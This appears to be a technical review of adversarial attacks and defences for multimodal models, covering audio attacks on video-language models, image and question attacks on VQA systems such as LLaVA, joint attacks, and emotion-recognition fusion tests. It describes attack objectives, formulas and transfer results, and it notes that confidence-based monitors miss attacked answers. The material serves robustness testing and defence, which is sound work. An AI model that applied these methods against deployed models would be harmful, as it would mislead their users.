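The researchers compared six objectives that target different points between the sound and the answer. The encoder objective makes the features of the altered sound point in a different direction from the clean ones. Three objectives target attention by lowering the scores of video tokens, raising the scores of audio tokens or making the whole pattern more random. The hidden-state objective moves the language model's internal features away from their clean values, and the output objective lowers the probability of the correct answer. The researchers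 also tested all six together with equal weight.

Each perturbation was trained on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, and tested on AVQA and two other datasets. Music-AVQA requires short answers to questions about musical performances. AVSD requires a description of a home video, and another language model marks the description as correct or incorrect. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that the attack turned wrong.

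| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder features | 89% | 13% | 57% |
| More attention to audio | 56% | 10% | 44% |
| Less attention to video | 19% | 8% | 49% |
| Random attention | 17% | 10% | 46% |
| Hidden states | 15% | 10% | 42% |
| Correct answer's probability | 10% | 11% | 50% |
| All six combined | 96% | 14% | 59% |

On AVQA, the combined attack reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%. Guessing would normally do better on a multiple-choice test, so the altered sound did more than deprive the model of useful audio. The model's average confidence was 0.93 on clean clips and still 0.85 on the wrong answers the attack produced, so a monitor that flags uncertain answers would miss many of these failures.

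The AVSD column is harder to interpret because even objectives that did little on AVQA changed over 40% of the verdicts. Long descriptions may be easy to disturb with any loud sound. A comparison with untrained noise of the same loudness would help separate the effect of training from the effect of loudness.

The low figures for Music-AVQA measure how well a sound trained on everyday scenes transfers to music, not how safe the model is on music. A sound trained on Music-AVQA with the encoder objective succeeded 89% of the time there and only 2% on AVQA. The model was about equally vulnerable on both datasets, but each needed its own perturbation. A tester who reuses a perturbation on new data can therefore record a success rate of 13% where a newly trained one would reach 89%.

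Attacks also transferred poorly between models. The researchers tested transfer with the output objective, which succeeded only 10% of the time on VideoLLAMA2 itself and 4–5% of the time on Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. Because the attack rarely worked even on its own target, these results are weak evidence about transfer. The encoder measurements are more informative. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point the same way. The attack lowered it to 0.50 on VideoLLAMA2's own encoder. On Qwen 3 Omni, even an attack trained on that model's own encoder left the similarity at 0.93. The encoder weakness may therefore be particular to some encoders.

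A listener would almost certainly notice the noise added in *SoundBreak*'s effective attacks. According to the paper's signal-to-noise figures, the noise had about 1.5 times the energy of the original sound for the encoder objective and about four times for the combined attack. The paper still describes these attacks as having low perceptual distortion, based on a similarity score computed from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. The results show what a loud, carefully shaped sound can do to a model with a clean video, so they aren't evidence about inaudible attacks.

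### Where the weakness lies

*SoundBreak* concludes from the 89% that the audio encoder is the critical bottleneck, but its supplementary results weaken that conclusion. The output objective's 10% came from a run of 300,000 steps on 2,000 clips. A run of 500,000 steps on 10,000 clips reached 93%, and one of 372,000 steps on 1,000 clips reached 87%. The encoder objective seems to find a damaging sound sooner, but attacking the answer directly can eventually do as much damage. Every audio attack also has to pass through the encoder, whatever its objective, so the encoder result identifies an efficient target but doesn't show that the later stages are robust.

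On clean clips, VideoLLAMA2's attention values averaged 9.0 for audio tokens and 15.5 for video tokens. The combined attack raised the audio average to 29.2 but lowered the video average only to 13.3. *SoundBreak* calls these values logits in one place and attention mass in another. If they are logits, the scores before conversion to attention shares, the pattern resembles the worked example above, where the video loses influence because the audio's scores rise.

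But attention alone does not explain which attacks succeed. The encoder objective left average attention values of 13.6 for audio and 14.0 for video. The objective that suppressed attention to video left almost the same values, 14.0 and 13.5, but succeeded on 19% of AVQA answers, compared with 89% for the encoder objective. The content of the corrupted audio features must account for most of that gap.

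Attack success also depends on which layers of the language model are targeted. Targeting audio attention in layers 1–10 gave 40% success, compared with 12% for layers 11–18 and 2% for layers 19–28. For hidden states, the early layers gave 33% and the others under 3%. Attacks on video attention worked best in the middle layers, at 28%. Targeting all layers together was better than targeting the best group only for audio attention. It reduced success to 15% for hidden states and 19% for video attention, so a tester who only targets all layers together may miss the stronger attack.

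In *FusionAudit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the weak point in 18 models that answer questions about images. They sorted the models by how the image enters the language model. In projection models, image features pass through a single connecting layer. Shallow-fusion models are trained at large scale on images and text together, but the image still enters only at the start. Deep-fusion models add image features again at later layers, or share layers between image and text from the beginning.

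To locate the damage, the researchers took images on which an attack had flipped the answer. They replaced the language model's internal features, from the first layer up to a chosen depth, with those from the clean image, and had the model answer again. This restored the right answer at some depth for 92% of the flips in projection models, 63% in shallow-fusion models and 26% in deep-fusion models. The pattern fits how the models take in images. The damage enters a projection model at one point, so clean early features can replace it, but a deep-fusion model takes in the altered image repeatedly.

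Zhang and colleagues treat the trend as a correlation because the models differ in training data and other respects as well as in fusion. The trend still holds within the Qwen family, where restoration undid 70% of flips in the models with shallow fusion and 21% in those with deep fusion.

They also compared two PGD attacks with the same budget of 8/255 per pixel value, one aimed at the image encoder and the other at the answer.

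| Type of model | Aimed at the encoder | Aimed at the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Projection (4 models) | 45% | 69% |
| Shallow fusion (7 models) | 41% | 54% |
| Deep fusion (7 models) | 17% | 40% |

On average, attacks aimed at the answer did more damage than attacks on the encoder at every level, whereas the ranking was reversed in *SoundBreak*'s main comparison. A model tested only with an encoder attack could therefore seem far more robust than it is.

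The fall from 45% to 17% seems to depend at least as much on the model family as on the depth of fusion. Six of the seven deep-fusion models belong to the Qwen family, and the encoder attack succeeded on only 9–12% of their answers. The rate was already 13–19% for three shallow-fusion Qwen models. In the Gemma family, the deep-fusion model failed more often (50%) than its two shallow-fusion predecessors (38% and 45%).

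*FusionAudit* also gives a reason not to treat attention as proof of influence. When the researchers printed a wrong answer across each image, attention to the printed area more than doubled in shallow- and deep-fusion models. But the attack succeeded on only 21% of questions in shallow-fusion models and 13% in deep-fusion ones. The deep-fusion models could read the text 81% of the time when asked, so they had taken in the false answer but mostly did not use it. Attention maps can help locate a problem, but confirming that an attack worked requires checking whether the answer changed.

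### Attacking the link between streams

An attack on one input might make a model fail by corrupting that stream's features or by breaking the connection between streams. *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a framework, MUROAN, to test the connection. Its "decoupling attack" removes the few pieces of the image or text that appear to link the two.

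The attack treats any model as two steps, one that produces fused features and one that turns them into an answer. It removes pieces of the input in turn and marks those whose removal changes the fused features. It then deletes combinations of the marked pieces, starting with the smallest combinations, until the answer changes or it reaches its limit of 500 rounds.

Vishwamitra and colleagues applied it to Pythia, a VQA model that multiplies image and question features, and to two hateful-meme classifiers. One classifier adds the image and text features, and the other, MMBT, combines them with attention. For comparison, they also ran Carlini and Wagner's image attack and a word-replacement attack on the text.

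| Model | Decoupling success | Input removed | Image and text attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, VQA | 100% | 1.2% | 86% |
| Adding features, memes | 97% | 16.9% | 59% |
| MMBT, memes | 83% | 5.7% | 47% |

The researchers conclude that testing with ordinary attacks overestimates robustness, partly because those attacks altered more than 93% of the image's data points. This compares small changes to nearly every value with the complete deletion of a few pieces. Because these are different kinds of budget, the percentages do not show which model is safer or which attack is stronger.

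Deleting part of a picture can also change the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model's answer changes to "Nothing" after the deletion, which may be reasonable if the deleted part showed what the question was about. The success rates for VQA would be more informative if people had checked that the original answers were still correct for the altered images.

The method also probably does not isolate the link between streams. It counts a piece of the input as important if removing it changes the fused features. A piece of the image that matters by itself would pass this test, even in a model that did not use the text. Stronger evidence would come from altered inputs that preserve the meaning of each stream, so that separate image and text models still handle them correctly but the fused model fails.

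For a tester, the attack's most useful result is the location of the smallest successful change, which was entirely in the image for some inputs, entirely in the text for others, and in both for others still. A model that passes separate tests on images and text may therefore still fail under a joint attack. After the researchers retrained MMBT on 247 decoupled examples, it classified nearly all of those correctly, but the attack could still find new ones that it got wrong.

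Vishwamitra and colleagues suggest that attention made MMBT more robust than the model that adds features. The attack succeeded less often on MMBT (83% against 97%), but it had to remove less of MMBT's input on average (5.7% against 16.9%), which is evidence that MMBT is less robust. The two classifiers also differ in much more than their fusion step, so comparing them cannot show which kind of fusion is more robust.

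### Missing streams and depth

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MERP*, replaced whole input streams with zeros and measured the effect at each layer of a fusion model. This simulates missing data rather than an attack, because the researchers did not search for the values that would do the most harm. The measurements are still useful here because they show how a fault in one stream affects successive layers of the same network.

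The researchers trained a six-layer model to recognise emotions from text, face and voice, always with all three streams present. The model joins the streams into one sequence and applies attention to the whole sequence in every layer. They then removed one or two streams and compared the features at each layer with those for the complete input, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the two sets of features have the same structure.

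| Streams removed | Similarity after layer 1 | Similarity after layer 6 | Attention to empty positions, layer 1 | Attention to empty positions, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Two | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.17 | 1.60 |

The attention figures divide the share that went to empty positions by the share an even split would give them, so 1 means an even split. By the last layer, the model was giving the missing streams more than their proportional share, and more than it had in the first layer. Zhao and colleagues infer that repeated fusion amplifies the fault because each round mixes the surviving evidence with empty positions. The features could also diverge because later layers specialise in the final decision, where small differences count for more. The divergence mattered for the output, since patterns of missing streams that left less similarity at layer 6 also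 changed more labels, with a correlation of −0.96 across the six patterns tested.

Depth here means the number of layers an error has passed through within one model, whereas in *FusionAudit* it means how far into the language model the image keeps entering. The growing disturbance in the six-layer model therefore does not conflict with the lower attack success in deep-fusion models.

The disturbance was also uneven across features and emotions. The 10% of features that changed most accounted for, on average, 66% of the change relevant to the classifier. When the same stream was missing, the share of labels that changed differed between emotions by 11–19 percentage points. A single reliability score for each stream would not show this unevenness, nor would a robustness test that reports only one average over all emotions.

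Merging the streams late does not guarantee a better result. Zhao and colleagues also tested LDDU, an emotion model that encodes each stream separately and merges the results late. When they zeroed every stream except the voice, LDDU kept less than 4% of its usual F1 score, which combines missed labels and false ones. Their own model, which first condenses all streams into a fixed number of tokens, kept 81%. In LDDU, the zeroed streams evidently still affected the output, whereas the averaging example assumed that a clean stream's contribution survives whatever happens to the others.

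Setting a stream to zeros is a quick test that gives a lower bound on the most damage an attacker could do by replacing the whole stream, since that attacker could choose zeros. The bound does not apply to an attacker with a small perturbation budget, who cannot turn a photograph or a voice recording into zeros. That attacker may do less damage than zeroing, but may also do more, because a carefully altered stream can push the model toward a wrong answer.

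## Testing visual question answering

Testers can alter the image, the question or both when attacking a visual question answering (VQA) model. A model's score without the image is a useful baseline. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, trained a language model on the questions alone, and it scored 39.5% on VQA v2, the most widely used dataset for the task. Most models that also received the images scored between 64% and 74%. If an altered image pushes a model's score well below 40% on this dataset, the attack has probably done more than remove useful information.

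### Targeted attacks on attention models

Many VQA models use attention to find the part of the image that a question is about. In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether this protects them from adversarial attacks. They attacked MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, and N2NMN, which assembles a different network from modules for each question. The attacker knew the model's parameters and changed only the image, aiming to make the model give one particular answer.

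The budget was a root-mean-square change of 20, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. That is loose by later standards, since moving every value by 8 gives a root-mean-square change of only 8. Within this budget, the attack minimised

$$L(x', y^t) + \lambda_1\big[\tau - L(x', y^p)\big] + \lambda_2 \max(0,\; d - B + \epsilon)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $y^t$ is the target answer, $y^p$ is the model's current answer, $d$ is the size of the change and $B$ is the budget. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the constant $\tau$ and the small margin $\epsilon$ are fixed in advance. The first term falls as the target becomes more probable. The second, which applies only while the model still gives another answer, falls as that answer becomes less probable. The third is zero until the change nears the budget, so the attack spends no effort on shrinking a change that is already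 small enough.

In the wide test, Xu and colleagues combined 6,000 question-answer pairs with five images. The attack produced the target answer 94–96% of the time on both models. A smaller test used 100 cases hand-picked so that both models answered correctly on the clean image and the target answer was wrong but plausible. The attack always succeeded in these cases. Studies that reuse the wide test's random pairing should exclude cases where the model already gives the target answer on the clean image.

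The attention maps changed along with the answers. In one example, both models attended to a stop sign in the clean image, but in the altered image they attended to a street sign and predicted a one-way sign. Attention offered little protection because the model computes it from the altered image, and an attacker with the parameters can follow the gradient through it. The experiment had no matching model without attention, so it doesn't show whether attention makes a model slightly more or less robust.

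Targeted attacks rarely succeeded when the target answer did not fit the question, such as a number for a question about colour. Their success rate fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. The researchers once tried to make MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?", and its top answer became "yes", with a probability of 4.2%. This counts as a failed attack, even though "yes" doesn't answer the question. A low success rate for targeted attacks is therefore poor evidence of robustness unless an untargeted attack also fails.

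Another of their tests shows how a large number of trials can mislead. They combined ten question-answer pairs with 5,000 images. The attack worked with every image for nine of the pairs and with none for the tenth. The 50,000 trials therefore gave little more information than ten would have, and adding questions would be more informative than adding images.

Newer models may not resist odd targets in the same way, because they write free text instead of choosing from a list of common answers. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tried to make LLaVA caption photographs with sentences such as "Please Reset Your Password". LLaVA is an open model that connects an image encoder to a language model. The attack succeeded almost every time, but it ran for 10,000 steps on only 25 images. Captioning also leaves more room for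 an odd reply than answering a question does.

### Image attacks on LLaVA

Malik and colleagues tested VQA with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which normally processes images with CLIP, a widely used encoder. The attacker had access to the model's parameters and could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 or 8/255.

They ran two attacks. The first was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It ran for 100 steps and pushed the model away from one reference answer. The second, which they call an ensemble attack, uses several of the reference answers that people gave. It sets aside each question once the model's score falls below a threshold, then attacks the rest again with greater numerical precision. VQA scoring accepts more than one answer, so an attack on a single reference answer may only move the model from "couch" to "sofa".

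The table gives average accuracy on four datasets, with 500 images from each: VQA v2, TextVQA (questions about writing in the image), VizWiz (photographs and questions from blind people) and OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge).

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Auto-PGD, 4/255 | Auto-PGD, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
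| Sim-CLIP | 46.4% | 28.0% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, robust | 36.6% | 26.1% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 45.8% | 35.2% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with further adversarial training | 49.4% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

On VQA v2, the ordinary CLIP model's accuracy fell from 75.5% to 26.3% under Auto-PGD at 8/255, and to zero under the ensemble attack at the same budget. Accuracy stayed at 26.3% only because Auto-PGD was the weaker attack, so testing with Auto-PGD alone would have overstated the model's robustness.

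### Robustly trained image encoders

All the encoders below CLIP in the table trained on attacked images. FARE and Sim-CLIP start from CLIP and train on attacked photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, while keeping their features close to CLIP's, so a developer can swap them into an existing model without retraining the rest. ViT-B/16 trained only on attacked ImageNet images. AdvXLCLIP-L trained on a web-scale set of attacked images with their captions, and AdvXL-G trained similarly, then trained further on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA's other parts to work with the new encoder.

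The headline gain of 11.7 percentage points is the difference between AdvXLCLIP-L (25.9%) and FARE (14.2%) under the ensemble attack, averaged over very unequal results. AdvXLCLIP-L scored about 18.5 points higher than FARE on both VQA v2 and OKVQA and 10.8 points higher on TextVQA, but 0.9 points lower on VizWiz, which is within sampling error for 500 images. This test therefore provides no evidence of an improvement for developers whose users resemble those of VizWiz.

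Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower score to the requirement that its features stay close to CLIP's. But AdvXLCLIP-L was also trained on far more attacked data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. They also conclude, mainly from ViT-B/16's poor results, that training on images alone does not carry over to VQA. That encoder is also smaller than the others, so its size may explain part of the result.

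AdvXL-G seems to have lost much of its ability to read text because of the last round of ImageNet training. Its clean accuracy on TextVQA was 22.6%, compared with 39.0% for AdvXLCLIP-L and 42.9% for CLIP. If an application involves labels or signs, the tester should check reading separately, because an average over datasets can hide such a loss.

The model in the table's bottom row also had adversarial training of the parts after the encoder. The researchers attacked each training image with three PGD steps at 4/255 and trained the connecting layer and the language model on the results, leaving the encoder fixed. This raised accuracy under the ensemble attack by 4.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4. When they updated the encoder too, accuracy under attack on VQA v2 was 39.2% instead of 42.8%. The same training lowered an ordinary CLIP model's clean accuracy from 54.6% to 36.6% and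 left its accuracy under the ensemble attack at zero, apparently because the language model can't learn to interpret features that an attacker controls so easily.

The best result, 42.8% on VQA v2, is only slightly above the 39.5% that the question-only model scored. The two models were trained differently and tested on different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that at 8/255 the most robust version of LLaVA makes limited use of the image.

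Malik and colleagues repeated part of the test on OpenFlamingo-7B, which brings image features into the language model through attention. AdvXLCLIP-L again beat CLIP and FARE. However, they scored models here by averaging clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so a model with 60% clean accuracy and 0% under attack would tie with one that scores 30% on both. A tester should therefore ask for the two figures separately.

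Other changes to a model's design give little protection. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found that enlarging LLaVA's language model from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its accuracy on VQA v2 under Auto-PGD at 8/255 only from 26.7% to 33.6%. They also gave a model two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and altered only the copy of the image that went to DINOv2. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 30.3%. Few real attackers could alter only one copy, but the result shows that a second encoder with a clean image did not protect the model, much as clean streams did not protect the three-stream models that Yang and colleagues attacked.

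### Random noise at test time

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image just before an ordinary CLIP-based LLaVA processed it. Under the ensemble attack, the noise raised accuracy from near zero to about the level of the robustly trained models, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

Noise seems to help by bringing the encoder's features closer to those of the clean image. Strong noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of an altered image and those of its clean original from 0.53 to 0.71. The attack relies on a precise pattern of pixel values, and noise disrupts that pattern more than it disrupts the objects in the picture. With a robustly trained encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so adding noise could do little to raise it.

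Random defences have a well-known weakness. An attacker who knows about the noise can search for a change that works on average over many noisy copies, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f(x + \delta + \eta_k,\; q),\; y\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer, $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ are random noise samples. Malik and colleagues built this averaging into the ensemble attack, using a noise range that covered the one in the defence, but the defence's noise still helped substantially.

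So they did run one adaptive attack, but they say the improvement does not extend to adaptive attackers with full white-box access. They present noise as a practical defence against a "black-box" attacker. Most testers would call this attacker gray-box, because it knows the model's architecture, parameters and gradients and lacks only the details of the processing at test time.

The robust encoders were tested against an attacker who knew the whole system, so their scores and the score with noise measure accuracy under different threats, even where the numbers match. The noise result also depends on how thoroughly the EOT attacker searched. Until adding more noisy copies and more steps stops lowering accuracy, a developer can claim only that noise withstood one noise-aware attack at a stated budget.

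### Rephrasing the question as a defence

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that rewording the question defends against altered images and takes even fewer resources. In their test on 1,000 examples from VQA v2, they first attacked each image using the original question. Another language model then reworded the question, and LLaVA-7B answered the new version with the altered image.

| Question given to LLaVA-7B | Clean image | Auto-PGD, 8/255 |
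|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 26.7% |
| Rephrased | 68.3% | 48.8% |
| Made longer | 57.1% | 42.2% |
| Made longer by a model told that the image might be altered | 69.8% | 50.0% |

Rephrasing recovered about half of the accuracy that the attack had removed. The 13-billion-parameter version improved similarly, from 33.6% to 54.8%.

The recovery may occur because the attack depends on the exact words of the prompt. In the researchers' captioning tests, putting a string of random characters before the request for a caption worked about as well as warning the model that the image might be altered. The string contains no information about the picture, so the benefit seems to come simply from changing the prompt.

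An attacker who expects the question to be rephrased could use the EOT formula with many wordings of the question instead of noise samples. Bhagwatkar and colleagues do not report such an attack. Their 48.8% therefore measures how well an image made for one wording transfers to another, and accuracy against an attacker who prepares for rephrasing could be much lower.

Their baseline was probably too high as well. The undefended 26.7% is close to the 26.3% that Malik and colleagues measured with Auto-PGD on nearly the same model. Malik and colleagues then reduced that figure to zero with their ensemble attack. When they retested the changes to captioning prompts under this attack, they found only marginal gains for ordinary models and somewhat more useful ones for models with robust encoders. They did not retest rephrased VQA questions, so rephrasing could help more there, but the captioning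 result makes it a poor defence to rely on alone.

### Small edits to the question

One way to attack a question without changing its correct answer is to add words that carry no content. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, chose such words with integrated gradients, a method that divides the credit for a model's answer among its inputs:

$$\text{credit}_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^0 + a(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

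Here $x$ is the list of numbers that encodes the question, $x^0$ encodes an empty question, and $F$ is the model's score for its answer. The method moves gradually from the empty question to the real one and adds up each number's effect on the score along the way. A word's credit is the sum of these totals for the numbers that encode it.

Words such as "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how" consistently received high credit. Halbe combined these words into natural-sounding phrases and put the phrases before or after the questions in VizWiz. Adding "in not many words" before "what is the color of this fruit?" changed one model's answer to "1", probably because "many" usually appears in questions about counting.

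The main target was Pythia, which won the 2018 VizWiz challenge. Its accuracy fell from 53% on the original questions to 42.3% with "in not many words" in front and 38.2% with "in not many words what is the answer to". Many VizWiz questions have no answer, so a model can score well by predicting that there is none, and Pythia scored 35.4% with no question. The question therefore added only 17.6 points, and the longer phrase removed 14.8 of them.

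The longer phrase raised the share of questions that Pythia labelled unanswerable from 58% to 97%. For a blind user, a refusal is less dangerous than a confident wrong answer about a medicine bottle, but a system that refuses almost every question is of little use. Halbe chose the phrases with a different model and dataset and used each one unchanged on every question. An attack that searched for the worst phrase for each question would probably do more damage.

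In *Assessing the Robustness of Visual Question Answering* (2019), Huang, Alfadly and colleagues added whole questions instead of phrases. They ranked a large pool of questions by similarity to each original question and appended three at a time to the original. To rank them, they expressed the original question as a weighted combination of a few questions from the pool and used the weights as similarity scores.

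Six models lost 5.9 to 13.6 percentage points of accuracy when the three most similar questions followed the original, and 11.6 to 18.8 points when the questions ranked 19th to 21st followed it. A graded test like this is more informative than a single edit because it shows how quickly accuracy declines. But less similar questions can also ask about something different. The pool for "What is the cat sitting on?" includes "What is this cat sitting on?", which is harmless, and "What is the giraffe sitting on?", which ranked fifth. A person who received both the cat and giraffe questions might reasonably wonder which one to answer. Only the first group of three comes close to preserving the original meaning, so the losses from later groups partly reflect confusion that people might share.

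Attention had no consistent effect on robustness. Huang and colleagues tested one model, MUTAN, with and without attention. The version with attention was more robust when the added questions came from a general pool, but less robust when they came from a pool of yes-or-no questions.

### New questions that people write to fool a model

Sheng and colleagues collected adversarial questions by paying workers to ask about a photograph until MoViE+MCAN, the model that won the 2020 VQA challenge, gave a wrong answer. Other workers checked that the answer was wrong and that the image was both necessary and sufficient for answering the question. Of 75,669 questions, 28,522 passed. Workers needed an average of about five tries and four minutes per success.

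The questions are ordinary and clear, such as what brand a television is or how many cartoon drawings are on a cat's tie. People scored 91% on them. Among the models that the workers had not been trying to fool, those that combined image and question scored 25% to 34%, although most of them exceeded 64% on VQA v2. Always giving the most common answer for the type of question would have scored 27%.

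These questions test what a model can do, whereas Halbe's phrases test whether it keeps an answer it already had. A model might fail on the television because it cannot read a small logo. A defence against altered inputs would not help in that case, because no attacker altered anything. The best score, 33.5%, came from M4C, a model that can read text in images.

Adversarial training did not help with this kind of failure. VILLA, which was trained this way, scored 25.1% in its smaller version and 25.8% in its larger one, while UNITER, a similar model without adversarial training, scored 25.2% and 26.9%. Testers should therefore report results on small edits and on new hard questions separately, because a developer could not tell from an average of the two whether to improve the model's robustness or its visual recognition.

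The test contains only questions that MoViE+MCAN failed on when workers were trying to fool it, so 26% is not an estimate of accuracy on typical questions. MoViE+MCAN scored 10.3%, but a second copy of the same design, trained from a different random start, scored 26.6%. The workers had partly found weaknesses specific to the first copy, so the test is harder for that copy than for any other model. For a new model, a tester can measure how often people fool it, which was 37.7% of attempts on MoViE+MCAN.

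### Altering both inputs

A joint attack has to coordinate small numeric changes to pixels with the replacement of whole words. *VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024) alternates between the two, and prepares the altered inputs without access to the target model. The attacker downloads a public model trained on pairs of images and text, prepares the inputs on this source model, and then sends them to the target, a model that answers questions.

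In each round, the attack first changes the image so that the source model's features for the altered input differ from the clean ones at every layer of the image encoder and of the part that combines image and text. Because the source model has learned to fill in missing words rather than answer questions, a language model turns the question and its correct answer into a statement, such as "The cat is sitting on a [blank]". The attack then changes the image again to make the source model less likely to recover the answer. After each step, the attack brings the pixel changes back within the allowed limit.

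The question changes less often. If the attack runs for $M$ rounds and the question has $W$ informative words, the attack updates the words only once every

$$\left\lfloor \frac{M}{W+1} \right\rfloor$$

rounds. With 40 rounds and three such words, that is every tenth round. Yin and colleagues chose this schedule because frequent word changes make the image gradients jump around, and because an average question in VQA v2 has only about six words to change.

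In those rounds, the attack computes how to shift each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to disturb the features most. Because no real word sits exactly at the new position, the attack takes substitutes that a language model considers plausible in the sentence and picks the one whose embedding is closest. It keeps the replacement only if the new sentence scores as similar enough to the original on an automatic measure. Such a measure can miss important changes, such as "left" to "right", so people still need to check the altered questions.

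Yin and colleagues used 6,000 questions from VQA v2 and 1,000 from TextVQA that all of their target models had answered correctly. Each of five models (ViLT, TCL, ALBEF and two sizes of VLMO) served as the source in turn, with the other four as targets. Attack success ranged from 13% to 61% on VQA v2 and from 8% to 47% on TextVQA. The table shows some source-target pairs on VQA v2, with the best text-only and image-only attack for each.

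| Source and target | Text only | Image only | Co-Attack (both) | VQAttack (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF to TCL | 7% | 35% | 27% | 61% |
| TCL to ALBEF | 6% | 38% | 33% | 58% |
| ViLT to ALBEF | 10% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| Larger VLMO to ViLT | 8% | 8% | 9% | 13% |

Co-Attack is the earlier joint attack that Zhang, Yi and Sang ran on ALBEF. On VQA v2, an image-only attack called SSP beat it in 15 of the 20 pairs. A joint attack that does worse than an image-only one has searched poorly for adversarial inputs, so Co-Attack's results are weak evidence of the models' robustness. Anyone who used it as the only joint test would have overestimated that robustness.

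VQAttack's image steps are also stronger than those of the image-only attacks, so its lead over them does not measure the value of changing the words. Yin and colleagues removed parts of the method for one pair of models and found that each part contributed, including the joint step. Six of their seven success rates on VQA v2 for attacks on the larger VLMO are identical whether the source model is ViLT or ALBEF. This looks like a copying error and needs checking before anyone builds on the results.

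Transfer depends heavily on how closely the source and target models are related. When the target was a version of the source model fine-tuned for VQA, VQAttack succeeded 62–79% of the time on VQA v2. Keeping the final parameters secret therefore gives limited protection to a developer who builds on a public model.

Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern among LLaVA models with different image encoders. Altered images transferred well between encoders of the same family and poorly between families, even when the models shared the same language model. None of these VQA studies tested the leading commercial models. Their newest attack figures are for LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-7B, two small open models that are several years old. An outsider who tests a commercial model usually has to prepare the altered images on a public encoder. If few of these attacks succeed, the model may be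 robust, or its encoder may be unlike the public one.

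## Testing emotion recognition and sentiment analysis

Face and voice share more information than the image and question in VQA, so a model is more likely to be able to use an unaltered face to compensate for an altered voice, provided it can use the face on its own. Tests that remove or disturb one input show that many emotion and sentiment models cannot do this.

### The datasets

RAVDESS, the set of acted recordings, contains 60 spoken clips from each of its 24 actors. According to *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, the actors spoke each of two sentences twice at each of two intensities, except in the neutral tone, which has only one intensity. Each actor therefore has four neutral clips and eight for each other emotion. A model that always answers "calm" would score 8/60, or 13.3%, so results should be compared with that baseline. Livingstone and Russo also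 released face-only and voice-only versions, which testers can use to train single-stream models for comparison.

Actors in a studio show emotions more clearly than most people do, so good results on RAVDESS are weak evidence of how well a model handles spontaneous speech. The split of the data also matters, because a model tested on actors from its training set could benefit from having trained on their faces. Chumachenko and colleagues trained on 16 actors, tuned on four and tested on four others, and averaged the results over five such splits.

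CMU-MOSI and its larger successor, CMU-MOSEI, contain short video clips of people giving opinions. The clips capture the speaker's words, voice and face, and are scored for sentiment from −3 to +3. MOSEI has 23,454 clips, and many researchers use ready-made features instead of the raw video, with 35 measurements of facial movement and 74 of the voice.

### Fusion by attention on RAVDESS

Chumachenko and colleagues built a model that uses each stream to decide which moments of the other matter. It compares every moment of the voice with every moment of the face:

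$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(\Phi_a W_q)(\Phi_v W_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi_a$ and $\Phi_v$ hold the voice and face features, with one row per moment. The matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ hold learned weights, and $d$ is the number of features compared. Each row of $A$ divides one voice moment's attention among the face moments. The sum of each column is the total weight of one face moment, and a similar calculation weights the voice, so the moments on which the streams agree count most. Altering the voice can change how much each face moment counts, but this step doesn't mix voice features into the face features.

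The researchers compared this design with others by replacing one stream with zeros. They also tried modality dropout, which removes or weakens a randomly chosen stream during training.

| Fusion and training | Both streams | Voice only | Face only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 76.0% | 18.6% | 22.8% |
| Attention weights, with dropout | 81.6% | 58.1% | 72.8% |
| Late transformer | 79.3% | 19.8% | 36.4% |
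| Late transformer, with dropout | 79.1% | 59.2% | 72.7% |
| One-way transformer | 77.8% | 24.3% | 13.3% |
| One-way transformer, with dropout | 76.6% | 54.8% | 13.3% |

The attention model scored only 22.8% from the face alone when trained without dropout, while the same design reached 72.8% when trained with dropout. The face therefore contained enough evidence, but the model had not learned to use it alone in ordinary training. The one-way transformer, which feeds one stream into the other, stayed at 13.3% even with dropout. Always predicting the same emotion would give exactly that score, so this design apparently cannot use the face without the voice.

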